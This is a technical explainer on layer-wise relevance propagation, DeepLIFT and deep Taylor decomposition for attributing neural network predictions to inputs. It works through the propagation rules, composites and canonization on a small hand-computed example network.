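# Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition

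## What it means to pass a prediction backward through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition explain single predictions of a trained neural network. They start from the score that the network computed for one class, such as "rooster" for a photograph, and pass it backward layer by layer, splitting it at each step until every pixel has a share. This share, called the pixel's relevance, is positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. A heatmap shows all the relevances as colours. Researchers also use these methods on text and DNA sequences.

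LRP is a family of rules for splitting the network's score. Some of those rules can be derived from a theory called deep Taylor decomposition. DeepLIFT instead splits the difference between the network's score and its score for a comparison input, such as a blank image.

All of these methods leave the trained model unchanged and explain its prediction for one input at a time. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish this from interpreting a whole class, which can be done by searching for the input that produces the highest class score. Such a prototype gives an idea of what the network has learned about boats in general, but does little to explain why it classified a particular photograph as a boat.

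### A network small enough to follow by hand

A neural network consists of neurons, units that each compute one number, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias. Training sets the weights and biases. The neuron then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In most of the networks that matter here the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. If a_j is the output, or activation, of neuron j and w_jk is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, then

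a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k).

The forward pass computes all activations from the input to the output. The last layer of a classifier usually has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and each neuron's raw score is called the logit of its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

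x1 = 2, x2 = 1

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) = ReLU(1) = 1

y = 2·h1 − h2 = 6 − 1 = 5

The output y plays the part of the logit. To explain the prediction is to divide the 5 between x1 and x2.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example of why to divide the logit, rather than the probability, among the inputs. Suppose a logit is the sum of two inputs, and a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, turns it into a probability. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 100 and 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to practically 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If the second input also goes to 100, the probability has no room to rise further, so the inputs split the same 0.5 and get 0.25 each. The first input now looks half as important, although its value is the same and it contributes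 100 to the logit in both cases.

Using the logit also has a drawback: an input that raises the logits of all classes equally receives relevance for every class, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by averaging each neuron's weights into the last layer over the classes and subtracting that average from each of those weights.

The backward pass can start from any class's logit, including that of a class the network rejected. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend starting from the correct class when the prediction is wrong, because this shows any evidence the network found for that class.

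### Dividing a score and measuring sensitivity

A feature attribution is a list of scores for one prediction, with one score per input feature. For a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms w_i·x_i plus a bias, the score for feature i is simply w_i·x_i.

An older approach uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. These rates differ from the amounts each input contributes to the output, as *Interpreting individual classifications of hierarchical networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) shows with a linear model. For example, if f(x) = 2·x1 + 2·x2, the input (3, −1) gives 6 − 2 = 4, and the input (−1, 3) gives −2 + 6 = 4. The gradient is (2, 2) for both inputs, but the contributions are (6, −2) for the first and (−2, 6) for the second, so only the contributions show which feature made the output positive.

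Montavon and colleagues explain the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity to the pixels shows what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas dividing the score among the pixels shows what makes it a car. Both can be worth knowing. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests such methods on a simulated chaotic system. It recommends LRP for checking which variables a model relies on, but describes it as less suited to diagnosing how unstable the system itself is.

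With ReLUs in between, even the contributions become unclear. In the example network both hidden sums are positive at the input (2, 1), so near that point the ReLUs change nothing and the output is

y = 2·(x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − 3·x2) = 5·x2.

The gradient is therefore 0 for x1 and 5 for x2. It is 0 for x1 because x1 raises y through h1 and lowers it by the same amount through h2. But setting x1 to zero reduces h1 to 1, h2 to 0 and the output from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Setting x2 to zero instead brings h1 to 2, h2 to 4 and the output to 0, a drop of 5. The two drops add up to 8, which is more than the original output of 5. Neither the gradient nor removing one input at a time determines how much of the 5 belongs to x1, because the effect of each input depends on the other.

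### The backward pass

Relevance propagation replaces this one hard division with many small ones. Write R_k for the relevance of neuron k, and R(j←k) for the share of it that neuron k sends down to neuron j in the layer below. The chosen output neuron starts with its logit as its relevance, and the other outputs start with zero. Each neuron k then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, so that the shares add up to what it had:

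Σ_j R(j←k) = R_k.

Each neuron j in the lower layer adds up what it receives from above:

R_j = Σ_k R(j←k).

The same two steps repeat in every layer until the relevance reaches the input. Together they guarantee conservation, the property that every layer holds the same total, equal to the explained score f(x):

Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k = f(x).

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out, so the total leaving the circuit equals the total that entered. In real networks, the totals are usually only approximately equal. Biases don't belong to any input, so relevance assigned to them never reaches the pixels. Some rules are also designed to drop a little relevance. The example network has no biases, so under a rule that drops nothing, the relevances of x1 and x2 must sum to exactly 5.

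Conservation alone does not determine the shares. In the example, y, h1 and h2 each send two shares, which gives six unknowns but only three conservation equations. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* with two deliberately useless heatmaps. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Both conserve the score. For the example network they would be (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 0), and neither way of dividing the score uses the weights.

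Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so different procedures with different results can all qualify. How a neuron's relevance is shared among its inputs depends on a further idea, that relevance should flow back along the paths that carried the signal forward. During the forward pass, neuron j contributes a_j·w_jk to neuron k, where a_j is the activation of j and w_jk is the weight between them. This product is zero if either the activation or the weight is zero, so it reflects both the input and how the model uses it. Bach and colleagues suggest that where a neuron's relevance and its total input are both positive, a larger positive contribution from below should never receive a smaller share.

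In the example, h1 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it seems natural to divide its relevance two to one. The neuron h2 is harder because it received 4 from x1 and −3 from x2, which sum to 1. One rule assigns x1 four times the neuron's relevance and x2 minus three times. Another ignores the negative contribution and assigns all the relevance to x1. The output neuron poses the same problem, with contributions of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2. Much of the difference between the propagation rules is in how they treat contributions of opposite sign, and this has a large effect on the result. For this network, the first rule gives x1 none of the output of 5, and the second gives it two-thirds.

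*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) considers all the ways relevance could flow through a network without loss and selects the one closest, in relative entropy, to a pattern of flow fixed in advance. The solution is unique once that pattern is fixed, but the pattern is still a free choice, and choosing a propagation rule now amounts to choosing it.

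The backward pass also takes little computation, because each neuron needs only its own relevance and the activations and weights just below it. Methods that cover up parts of the input must run the network again for every part. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed both approaches on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. LRP produced about 204 explanations a second, and covering up patches produced 2.4. However, LRP requires access to the inside of the model and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

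### Where the methods came from

The idea of working backward from a classifier's score is older than LRP. Landecker and colleagues presented contribution propagation in April 2013. Explanations already existed for additive classifiers, whose score is a sum of one term per feature. Landecker and colleagues studied networks that ended in an additive classifier, but its features were complicated functions of the pixels, computed by layers that alternately matched patterns and took maxima. They computed the contribution of each top-level feature and then worked down through the network, dividing each node's contribution among its inputs in shares that lay between 0 and 1 and summed to 1. At a node that took a maximum, the largest input received the whole contribution, and tied inputs split it equally.

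They tried the method on a network that distinguished photographs of chairs from photographs of dalmatians with 94% accuracy. Among 60 test images, they counted by eye 5 that were classified correctly but had most of the evidence in the background. This result is small and informal, but accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

Bach and colleagues, a group based mainly in Berlin, introduced LRP in July 2015. They wanted to trace an image classifier's decision to single pixels, both in neural networks and in the "bag of words" models still common in computer vision, which summarise an image by statistics of its small patches. They objected that the gradient's value at an input has no direct relation to the score there, and that the gradient need not point toward the nearest input at which the classifier would be undecided. Their scheme does not require the network's functions to be differentiable.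 It also allows a negative share at any layer, when a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the total of the neuron above. In contribution propagation, the shares inside the network were never negative, so negative values could originate only at the final classifier.

The same paper considered an alternative, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near some point by its value and gradient there. If the score is zero at that point, the terms of the expansion divide the image's score among its pixels. But a good point is hard to find. A search close to the image can end at a point that looks identical to it, which makes the explanation uninformative.

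This left LRP with workable rules but little theory, which deep Taylor decomposition was meant to supply. In their preprint of December 2015, Montavon and colleagues described the existing choice of rules as mainly heuristic. They replaced the single Taylor expansion of the whole network with many small ones, one per neuron, each simple enough to solve on paper. For image classifiers, this produced rules resembling those of Bach and colleagues, with specific values for settings that had previously been a matter of judgement. The journal version appeared in May 2017, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short account by Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where part of the group worked.

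Stanford researchers introduced DeepLIFT in a 2016 preprint and revised the method in 2017. They designed it to address a flaw in using gradients to measure importance. A ReLU that is not firing has a gradient of zero, even though its inactivity can be informative. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output reaches its maximum once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient for each is zero, and switching off either one alone doesn't change the output. Gradients and one-at-a-time removal would therefore both assign no importance to either input, although switching off both inputs would make the output collapse.

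Their other example is a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As its input passes 10, the output begins to rise smoothly from zero, but the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to 10, with a matching −10 assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT avoids both faults by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and still needs only one backward pass.

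## The propagation rules of LRP

The main LRP rules all compute the shares R(j←k) from the contributions in the forward pass. Write z_jk for the contribution a_j·w_jk, and z_k for the total that neuron k computes before its ReLU:

z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k.

In the example network, h1 receives contributions of 2 and 1 (total 3), h2 receives 4 and −3 (total 1), and y receives 6 and −1 (total 5).

### LRP-0: shares in proportion to contributions

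The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives each lower neuron the same fraction of the relevance as it contributed to the total:

R(j←k) = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k.

For the example, starting from a relevance of 5 at y, the steps are:

y to h1: (6/5) · 5 = 6

y to h2: (−1/5) · 5 = −1

h1 to x1: (2/3) · 6 = 4

h1 to x2: (1/3) · 6 = 2

h2 to x1: (4/1) · (−1) = −4

h2 to x2: (−3/1) · (−1) = 3

So x1 gets a total relevance of 4 − 4 = 0, and x2 gets 2 + 3 = 5. The share of 3 that x2 gets from h2 is positive because x2 lowers h2, and h2 lowers the output. The zero for x1 is the sum of two large shares that cancel, but a heatmap can't show this cancellation.

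Bach and colleagues point out that this rule can produce arbitrarily large shares when the total z_k is close to zero. Suppose x2 is 1.3 instead of 1. Then h2 receives 4 and −3.9, its total is 0.1, and the two fractions are 40 and −39. The output is now 6.5, and h2 has a relevance of only −0.1, so its shares are −4 for x1 and 3.9 for x2. These shares stay finite because under LRP-0 a neuron's relevance shrinks along with its activation. (In a ReLU network, using LRP-0 in every layer is the same as computing gradient × input.) If a different rule in the layer above gave h2 a relevance that didn't shrink with its activation, the shares could become arbitrarily large. The formula also divides by zero when the total is exactly zero.

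Even in the finite version, the neuron h2 moves about 4 units of relevance from x1 to x2, although it changes the output by just 0.1. A deep network has many neurons whose inputs nearly cancel like this, and their shares can outweigh the rest of the explanation.

### LRP-ε: damping neurons with weak totals

LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R(j←k) = z_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) · R_k,

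where sign(z_k) is −1 for a negative total and 1 otherwise. Compared with LRP-0, this multiplies every share by |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε). With ε = 1, the output neuron in the example passes on 5/6 of its relevance, h1 passes on 3/4, and h2 only 1/2. The damping is strongest where the total is small, and therefore where large contributions have cancelled. In the variant with x2 = 1.3, it reduces the transfer through h2 from about 4 units to about 0.3.

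Adding ε makes some relevance disappear. In the original example, h1 receives 5 and h2 receives −0.83. Then x1 gets 2.5 − 1.67 = 0.83, and x2 gets 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5. These add up to 3.33, so the damping has absorbed a third of the score. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of it. Bach and colleagues left ε out when they explained a classifier of handwritten digits because relevance leaked away, especially in explanations of a digit's score for a wrong class.

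Two papers that both report using "LRP-ε" may have used quite different methods, because the choice of ε matters a lot and varies widely. RelevancePropagation.jl's *API Reference*, the documentation of an LRP package for the Julia language, gives a default of one millionth, which only prevents division by zero and on the example would give practically the same result as LRP-0. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue images, uses ε = 1 in the final classification layer. Bach and colleagues tried both 0.01 and 100 on a network for photographs. A fixed ε also has a different effect in each layer, since some layers have much larger totals than others. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to programming LRP, therefore sets ε to a fraction of the typical size (the root mean square) of the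 layer's totals, using a tenth for a digit classifier and a quarter for VGG-16.

### LRP-αβ and the z+ rule: separating the signs

Bach and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid small denominators without absorbing relevance. LRP-αβ divides the positive and the negative contributions separately. Write z⁺ for max(0, z) and z⁻ for min(0, z). Then

R(j←k) = ( α · z_jk⁺ / Σ_i z_ik⁺ − β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_i z_ik⁻ ) · R_k, with α − β = 1.

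Each sum contains only contributions of one sign, so its terms cannot cancel. The parameters α and β set how much weight each sign gets.

This rule is written in two ways. The original paper put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so its setting α = 2, β = −1 is the same as α = 2, β = 1 here. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses the older form. In that form, the natural-looking setting α = β = ½ gives negative contributions a positive share. In the example, h1 and h2 would each get 2.5 from the output neuron, although h2 lowered the output.

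The simplest case is α = 1, β = 0, known as the z+ rule. It shares relevance among the positive contributions and ignores the rest:

R(j←k) = z_jk⁺ / Σ_i z_ik⁺ · R_k.

In the example:

y to h1: (6/6) · 5 = 5

y to h2: 0

h1 to x1: (2/3) · 5 = 3.33

h1 to x2: (1/3) · 5 = 1.67

Neuron h2 has no relevance to pass on, so these values are final, and they sum to 5. The rule has no parameter to tune, and it never produces negative relevance from a positive score.

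But ignoring inhibition can give credit to inputs that do nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that under some LRP rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The z+ rule is one of them. Take a network that computes

y = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1)

with a separate hidden neuron for each term. Its output never depends on x1. At the input (2, 1) the output is 1, the positive contributions are 1 and 2, and the z+ rule assigns two-thirds of the output to x1. LRP-0 correctly assigns it nothing.

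With α = 2 and β = 1, negative contributions count too. The steps for the example network are:

y to h1: 2 · (6/6) · 5 = 10

y to h2: −1 · (−1/−1) · 5 = −5

h1 to x1: 2 · (2/3) · 10 = 13.33

h1 to x2: 2 · (1/3) · 10 = 6.67

h2 to x1: 2 · (4/4) · (−5) = −10

h2 to x2: −1 · (−3/−3) · (−5) = 5

This gives 3.33 for x1 and 11.67 for x2, a total of 15 instead of 5. The output neuron conserves relevance, since 10 − 5 = 5, and so does h2, since −10 + 5 = −5. The surplus comes from h1, which receives only positive contributions and so passes down twice its relevance of 10, with no negative part to offset the excess.

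Choosing α − β = 1 conserves relevance in every layer only if every neuron with relevance to redistribute has contributions of both signs. Papers tend to omit this requirement. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, state that this choice enforces conservation in every layer, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists the equivalent condition α + β = 1 as a guarantee.

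At h1 the negative part of the formula is zero divided by zero, which software has to handle. The documentation of RelevancePropagation.jl gives the formula without an exception for such neurons, but it describes a function that adjusts denominators to keep the calculation stable. Adding a tiny number to the denominator makes the undefined fraction zero, which avoids the error but leaves the doubling in place.

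One possible fix is to use α = 1, β = 0 at any neuron without negative contributions. In the example, h1 would then pass 6.67 to x1 and 3.33 to x2, and the final values would be −3.33 and 8.33. These sum to 5, but x1 has changed from evidence for the output to evidence against it. An implementation detail that a paper might not mention can therefore change the sign of an input's relevance.

In a large layer with weights of both signs, almost all neurons are likely to have some negative contributions. Average-pooling layers are an exception, because their weights are all positive and the ReLU activations they receive are never negative. The package's example avoids the doubling in pooling layers by applying LRP-ε to them and LRP-αβ only to convolutional layers.

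### LRP-γ: a tilt toward positive weights

LRP-γ, a later rule, lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before computing the shares:

R(j←k) = a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / (Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) + b_k + γ·b_k⁺) · R_k.

With γ = 1, positive weights count double, so the contributions to y become 12 and −1, those to h1 become 4 and 2, and those to h2 become 8 and −3. The output neuron then sends (12/11) · 5 = 5.45 to h1 and −0.45 to h2. From these, x1 receives 3.64 − 0.73 = 2.91 and x2 receives 1.82 + 0.27 = 2.09.

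Setting γ to zero gives LRP-0, and as γ grows, LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule. Unlike the z+ rule, LRP-γ allows negative relevance at any finite γ. Unlike LRP-0, it limits how much a neuron can amplify the relevance it receives. For an active ReLU neuron with no bias, let P be the sum of the positive contributions and N the total size of the negative ones. Since the neuron is active, P is larger than N, so the denominator (1 + γ)·P − N is larger than γ·P. The positive shares therefore add up to less than (1 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance, which is 2 times for γ = 1 and 5 times for γ = 0.25, the package's default.

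The argument holds only for non-negative inputs and a positive total. A positive weight on a negative input produces a negative contribution, which the rule would then favour. Pixel values can be negative after the usual preprocessing, which is one reason the first layer of an image classifier has its own rules. The total can also be negative at the output, when the explained class has a negative logit. For example, if the contributions are 6 and −8, γ = 1/3 raises the 6 to 8 and the denominator becomes zero. RelevancePropagation.jl includes a generalised version that handles both cases by taking the sign of each input into account and favouring negative contributions when the neuron's output is negative.

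For the example network, the results are as follows.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1.92 | 3.08 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.91 | 2.09 | 5 |
| z+ rule (LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0) | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.33 | 11.67 | 15 |

Four of the six results conserve the score exactly, but they differ in which input is more important. Changing γ from 0.25 to 1 reverses the order. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* treats this dependence on settings as the main problem with the modified rules, since users have to adjust the parameters or mix rules to suit the dataset.

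### Biases, activation functions and pooling

A bias gets a share of the relevance like any other contribution, so it changes how much the inputs get. Under LRP-0, the inputs of neuron k together get R_k · (1 − b_k/z_k). If h1 had a bias of 3, its total would be 6, and half of its relevance would go to the bias. A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −1, the total would be 2, and x1 and x2 would get 2/2 and 1/2 of the relevance of h1, or one and a half times that relevance together. Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can be spread over the inputs if exact conservation is needed.

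Papers differ on how the z+ rule treats biases. Bach and colleagues add the positive part of the bias to the sum of positive contributions, so a positive bias receives a share of the relevance. The 2016 formula of Samek and colleagues leaves the bias out of that sum, so the inputs receive all the relevance. This conserves total relevance, but it attributes to the image evidence that the network would have added for any image.

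The ReLU needs no rule. LRP passes relevance through it unchanged, then divides that relevance according to the contributions to the neuron's total. A neuron that the ReLU has switched off has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above, and the rules given here assign it no relevance. Bach and colleagues observe that the activation function matters only indirectly, through the activation it produces and the relevance that activation receives from the layer above. When they trained digit classifiers with ReLUs and with the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent, the heatmaps were similar.

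Networks for images also contain pooling layers, which replace each small block of activations with its average or its maximum. Average-pooling is an ordinary linear layer with equal positive weights, so the usual rules apply. Suppose a block holds the activations 4, 2, 1 and 1, and its pooled output has a relevance of 8. LRP-0 then assigns the four neurons relevances of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, suggest that the winner takes all, as in contribution propagation, so the neuron with the activation of 4 gets the whole 8. Bach and colleagues arrive at the same rule as a limiting case. They consider a family of pooling functions with a parameter p, in which neuron j gets the share

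a_j^p / Σ_i a_i^p.

For p = 1, this rule shares relevance proportionally, and as p grows it approaches winner-take-all, where the largest activation receives all the relevance. Montavon instead treats max-pooling as average-pooling during the backward pass, which spreads relevance over the block, including neurons whose activations max-pooling discarded. Winner-take-all follows the network's computation more closely, but it puts all the relevance on one position even when a neighbour was almost as strong.

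### Negative relevance, and why positive rules became popular

Negative relevance means that an input is evidence against the explained class. An input receives negative relevance when it lowers the activation of a neuron that supports the class or raises the activation of one that opposes it, as x1 does through h2.

For example, when Bach and colleagues explained why a network recognised a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top of the digit had strongly positive relevance. When they explained the score for 9 on the same image, that space had negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there closing the loop. Under all the rules above, an input of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance, so the researchers coded white as −1 and black as 1 to allow blank areas to receive relevance.

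They also tested whether the negative values affected the network's classification. They took images of the digit 3, computed heatmaps for the class 8, and inverted the pixels with the most negative relevance first. Once enough pixels had been inverted, the network classified the images as 8. The same procedure on images of 4, using heatmaps for the class 9, raised the score for 9 only moderately and mostly produced a noisy blob on a stick. So the negative pixels did show evidence against a class, but inverting them did not always produce a convincing example of that class.

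Montavon explains the class "castle" for a photograph of a street scene, to which VGG-16 gives a logit of 11.0 for "castle" and 7.1 for "street sign". The explanation assigns positive relevance to the outline of the castle and negative relevance to a traffic sign in front of it.

However, the amount of negative relevance in a heatmap depends heavily on the rule. The z+ rule produces none for a positive score. At every neuron with contributions of both signs, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns half as much negative relevance as positive relevance. In the example, the output neuron received contributions of 6 and −1, but the rule assigned relevances of 10 and −5, so the relevance of h2 is five times its contribution. Negative relevance under this rule can show where the opposing evidence is, but its amount indicates little about how strong that evidence was.

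LRP-0 doesn't impose such a ratio, but its heatmaps of deep networks are hard to read. Positive and negative pixels are finely mixed, and the meaning of a single pixel is rarely clear. LRP-0 follows the gradient closely, and Samek and colleagues connect the problem to "shattered gradients", where the gradient of a deep network changes so abruptly from one input to the next that it resembles noise. They also argue that the separate effect of each pixel is often impossible to determine in convolutional layers, and that assigning relevance to groups of pixels that act together is more practical. Favouring positive contributions has this effect, because neighbouring pixels no longer receive large shares of opposite sign.

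Bach and colleagues saw the difference on a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. With ε = 0.01 the heatmaps had the finest grain and contained the most negative relevance. With ε = 100 they were coarser and more positive, and with α = 2 and β = 1 (in today's notation) they were mostly positive. The researchers suspected that neurons with small totals produce much of the negative relevance, because large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel in them. They described this argument as qualitative and had checked it on a small number of images.

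Observations like these led researchers to favor positive rules. In 2016 Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1, partly because the heatmaps were "nice-looking and sharp". *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used α = 1 and β = 0, which keeps every relevance positive. Researchers formed these preferences by looking at heatmaps and judging which ones made sense. A clean heatmap is easier to read, but its clarity is weak evidence that it describes the network correctly. In the example network, the rule that produces speckled heatmaps is the one that agrees with the local formula y = 5·x2. In their later chapter, Samek and colleagues still suggest the z+ rule as a first choice for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network, but warn that it tends to be too unselective on typical image classifiers. It can even highlight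 nearly the same pixels whichever class is being explained.

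## Choosing rules layer by layer and implementing them

LRP-0 is noisy in deep networks and the z+ rule leaves out opposing evidence, so researchers usually use one rule for the upper layers of a network and another for the lower ones. An assignment of rules to layers is called a composite.

### Composites

A typical image classifier starts with convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below. It ends with a few dense layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. The dense layers usually get LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε. These layers combine features into class scores, and a feature that raises one class's score often lowers another's, so a rule that left out negative weights would lose much of what separates the classes. Logits can also be negative, which the positive rules don't allow for.

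The convolutional layers use the z+ rule, LRP-αβ or LRP-γ, which limit the noise that would otherwise build up over many layers. The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative and a value of zero is a colour like any other. One option is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights. A first-layer neuron in VGG-16 covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so this blurs the heatmap only slightly. Another option is the box rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

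In the example network, suppose the output neuron uses LRP-0 and the hidden neurons use the z+ rule. The output neuron sends relevance of 6 to h1 and −1 to h2. Then h1 sends 4 to x1 and 2 to x2, and h2 sends its −1 to x1, the only input that raised it. The total relevance is 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. With the z+ rule in both layers, x1 had 3.33 because the rule ignored h2's negative contribution to the output.

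*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) calls the combination of LRP-ε, the z+ rule and the flat rule an established best practice. The combination became common because its heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues were the first to measure the difference, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). They explained VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images and a shallower network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where images often show several kinds of object. In both collections, people had drawn boxes around the objects.

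Their measure μ is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box of the explained class. Because large boxes are easy to hit, they also computed a weighted version,

μ_w = (R_in / R_tot) · (S_tot / S_in),

where R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the corresponding areas. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives μ_w = 1. The averages were as follows.

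| Rules | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2, β = 1, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α = 2, β = 1 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite with z+, flat first layer | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Composite with z+ | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α = 2, β = 1 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z+ in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

LRP-0 is the best single rule on CaffeNet but the worst on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's greater depth. LRP-αβ tends to highlight every object in the image, which lowers its score more on Pascal VOC than on ImageNet. The composites do well on both networks, but their advantage on ImageNet is mostly limited to small objects. For bounding boxes covering up to a quarter of the image, the best composite placed 39.7% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 33.2% for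 α = 2, β = 1 in every layer. Over all boxes, the figures were 71.4% and 70.6%.

The measure assumes that the networks recognise objects by the objects themselves. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced pixels with average values and found that the class's logit fell faster when the pixels were on the object than when they were in its surroundings. That supports the assumption on average. But if a network relied on the background in a particular image, a heatmap that correctly showed this would get a low score.

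### Four steps per layer

A tutorial from TU Berlin breaks the backward pass through a layer into four steps. Let ρ be a function that modifies the weights according to the chosen rule. For LRP-0 it leaves them unchanged, for LRP-γ it enlarges the positive ones, and for the z+ rule it sets the negative ones to zero (which is correct as long as the activations are non-negative). Then:

1. z_k = ε + Σ_j a_j·ρ(w_jk), a forward pass with modified weights, including the bias if there is one
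2. s_k = R_k / z_k, a division for each upper neuron
3. c_j = Σ_k ρ(w_jk)·s_k, a backward pass
4. R_j = a_j·c_j, a multiplication by the activations

The composite above applies the z+ rule to the example's hidden layer, which changes the weights into h2 from 2 and −3 to 2 and 0. With a negligible ε, step 1 gives totals of 3 and 4. Step 2 divides the relevances, 6 and −1, by these totals to give 2 and −0.25. Step 3 gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for x1 and 2 for x2. Multiplying these by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives relevances of 3 and 2, as before.

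In step 3, c_j is the derivative of Σ_k z_k·s_k with respect to a_j if the s_k are held constant. Deep learning libraries already compute such derivatives for training, by automatic differentiation, so programmers can use the same code for a convolution, a dense layer or average-pooling. The explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, plus the repeated forward step in each layer.

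Zennit, a library for the deep learning framework PyTorch, temporarily replaces the gradient of each layer with an LRP rule, so that an ordinary gradient computation returns relevance. Users can assign rules by layer type or by the name of a single layer. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* also describes ready-made combinations of rules, called composites, including one with LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the box rule. The main restriction, according to Zennit's *Getting started*, is that every part of the model, including its activation functions, must be a PyTorch module, the framework's standard building block.

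### Making equivalent networks give the same heatmap

Many LRP rules give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function with different layers. The usual cause is batch normalisation, a layer that stabilises training by rescaling activations. After training, it only multiplies activations by constants and adds constants, so it could be merged into the neighbouring layer without changing the function.

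Suppose that h1 in the example first computes x1 + x2 + 3 = 6, and a batch normalisation layer then subtracts 3, so the result is still 3. The z+ rule originally split h1's relevance of 6 into 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. With the added layer, the rule ignores the subtraction and passes all 6 units to the sum before it. If positive biases receive a share, the bias of 3 takes half, leaving 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which is half their original relevance even though the function hasn't changed.

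Canonization avoids this by rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it. Let m and v be the mean and variance stored in the batch normalisation layer, g and c its learned scale and shift, and δ a small constant. A preceding layer with weights w and bias b absorbs it as follows:

w_new = g·w / √(v + δ)

b_new = g·(b − m) / √(v + δ) + c.

In the example, this changes the bias from 3 to 0 and restores the original network. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covered batch normalisation placed either before or after the activation function. DenseNets are harder, because each block passes its output to many later blocks and a ReLU separates the batch normalisation from the next convolution. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) solved this by giving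 the ReLU an adjusted threshold, moving it in front of the batch normalisation, and then merging the batch normalisation into the convolution.

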